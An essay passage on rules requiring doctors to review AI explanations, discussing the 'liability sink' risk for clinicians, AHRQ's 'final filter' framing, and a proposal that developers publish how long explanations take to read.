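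There is still a good case for rules that assume doctors engage with AI explanations. Doctors can't check what developers haven't disclosed, and developers have little reason to disclose it if nobody asks. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that seeing how an AI reached its recommendation can help doctors reconsider their own judgement and improve their practice. The rules also help doctors who want to reject a recommendation. The AI Act would require that they have the authority to override the system, so a manager couldn't reasonably tell them to follow it every time.

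The main objection is that such rules make the clinician responsible for problems she can't control. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, warn that companies that simply add a clinician as a final checkpoint risk turning her into a "liability sink". She would draw blame away from the people who designed, sold and bought the system, as a heat sink draws heat away from other parts of a machine.

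Their white paper is based on simulated consultations in which British clinicians used mock AI tools to advise actors playing patients about starting insulin or having a caesarean. The clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This shows what they believed, not what a court would decide. The MPS Foundation, which supports research into the risks clinicians face, funded the project. But the belief alone could lead clinicians to avoid the tools, which is the "off-switch" in the title.

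AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, also describes clinicians moving from making the diagnosis or writing the message themselves to reviewing what an AI has produced. They become the "final filter", often with limited insight into how the AI reached its conclusion.

Rules that assume a doctor can review the AI's reasons are most open to objection when her schedule makes that impossible. If a patient is harmed, the developer can point to the explanation on the screen, and the hospital can point to its policy that doctors must use their own judgement. Both have complied with the rule, and the doctor is the only one who hasn't.

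Regulators could require developers to measure how long clinicians need to read an explanation well enough to catch a planted error, and to publish that time alongside the system's accuracy. Hospitals would then have to show that their schedules allow that much time. If an explanation takes a minute to read and the schedule leaves 20 seconds, the hospital shouldn't be able to count the doctor as a safeguard. It would have to give her fewer cases, provide an explanation that is quicker to read, or make the system safe enough to use without her check.
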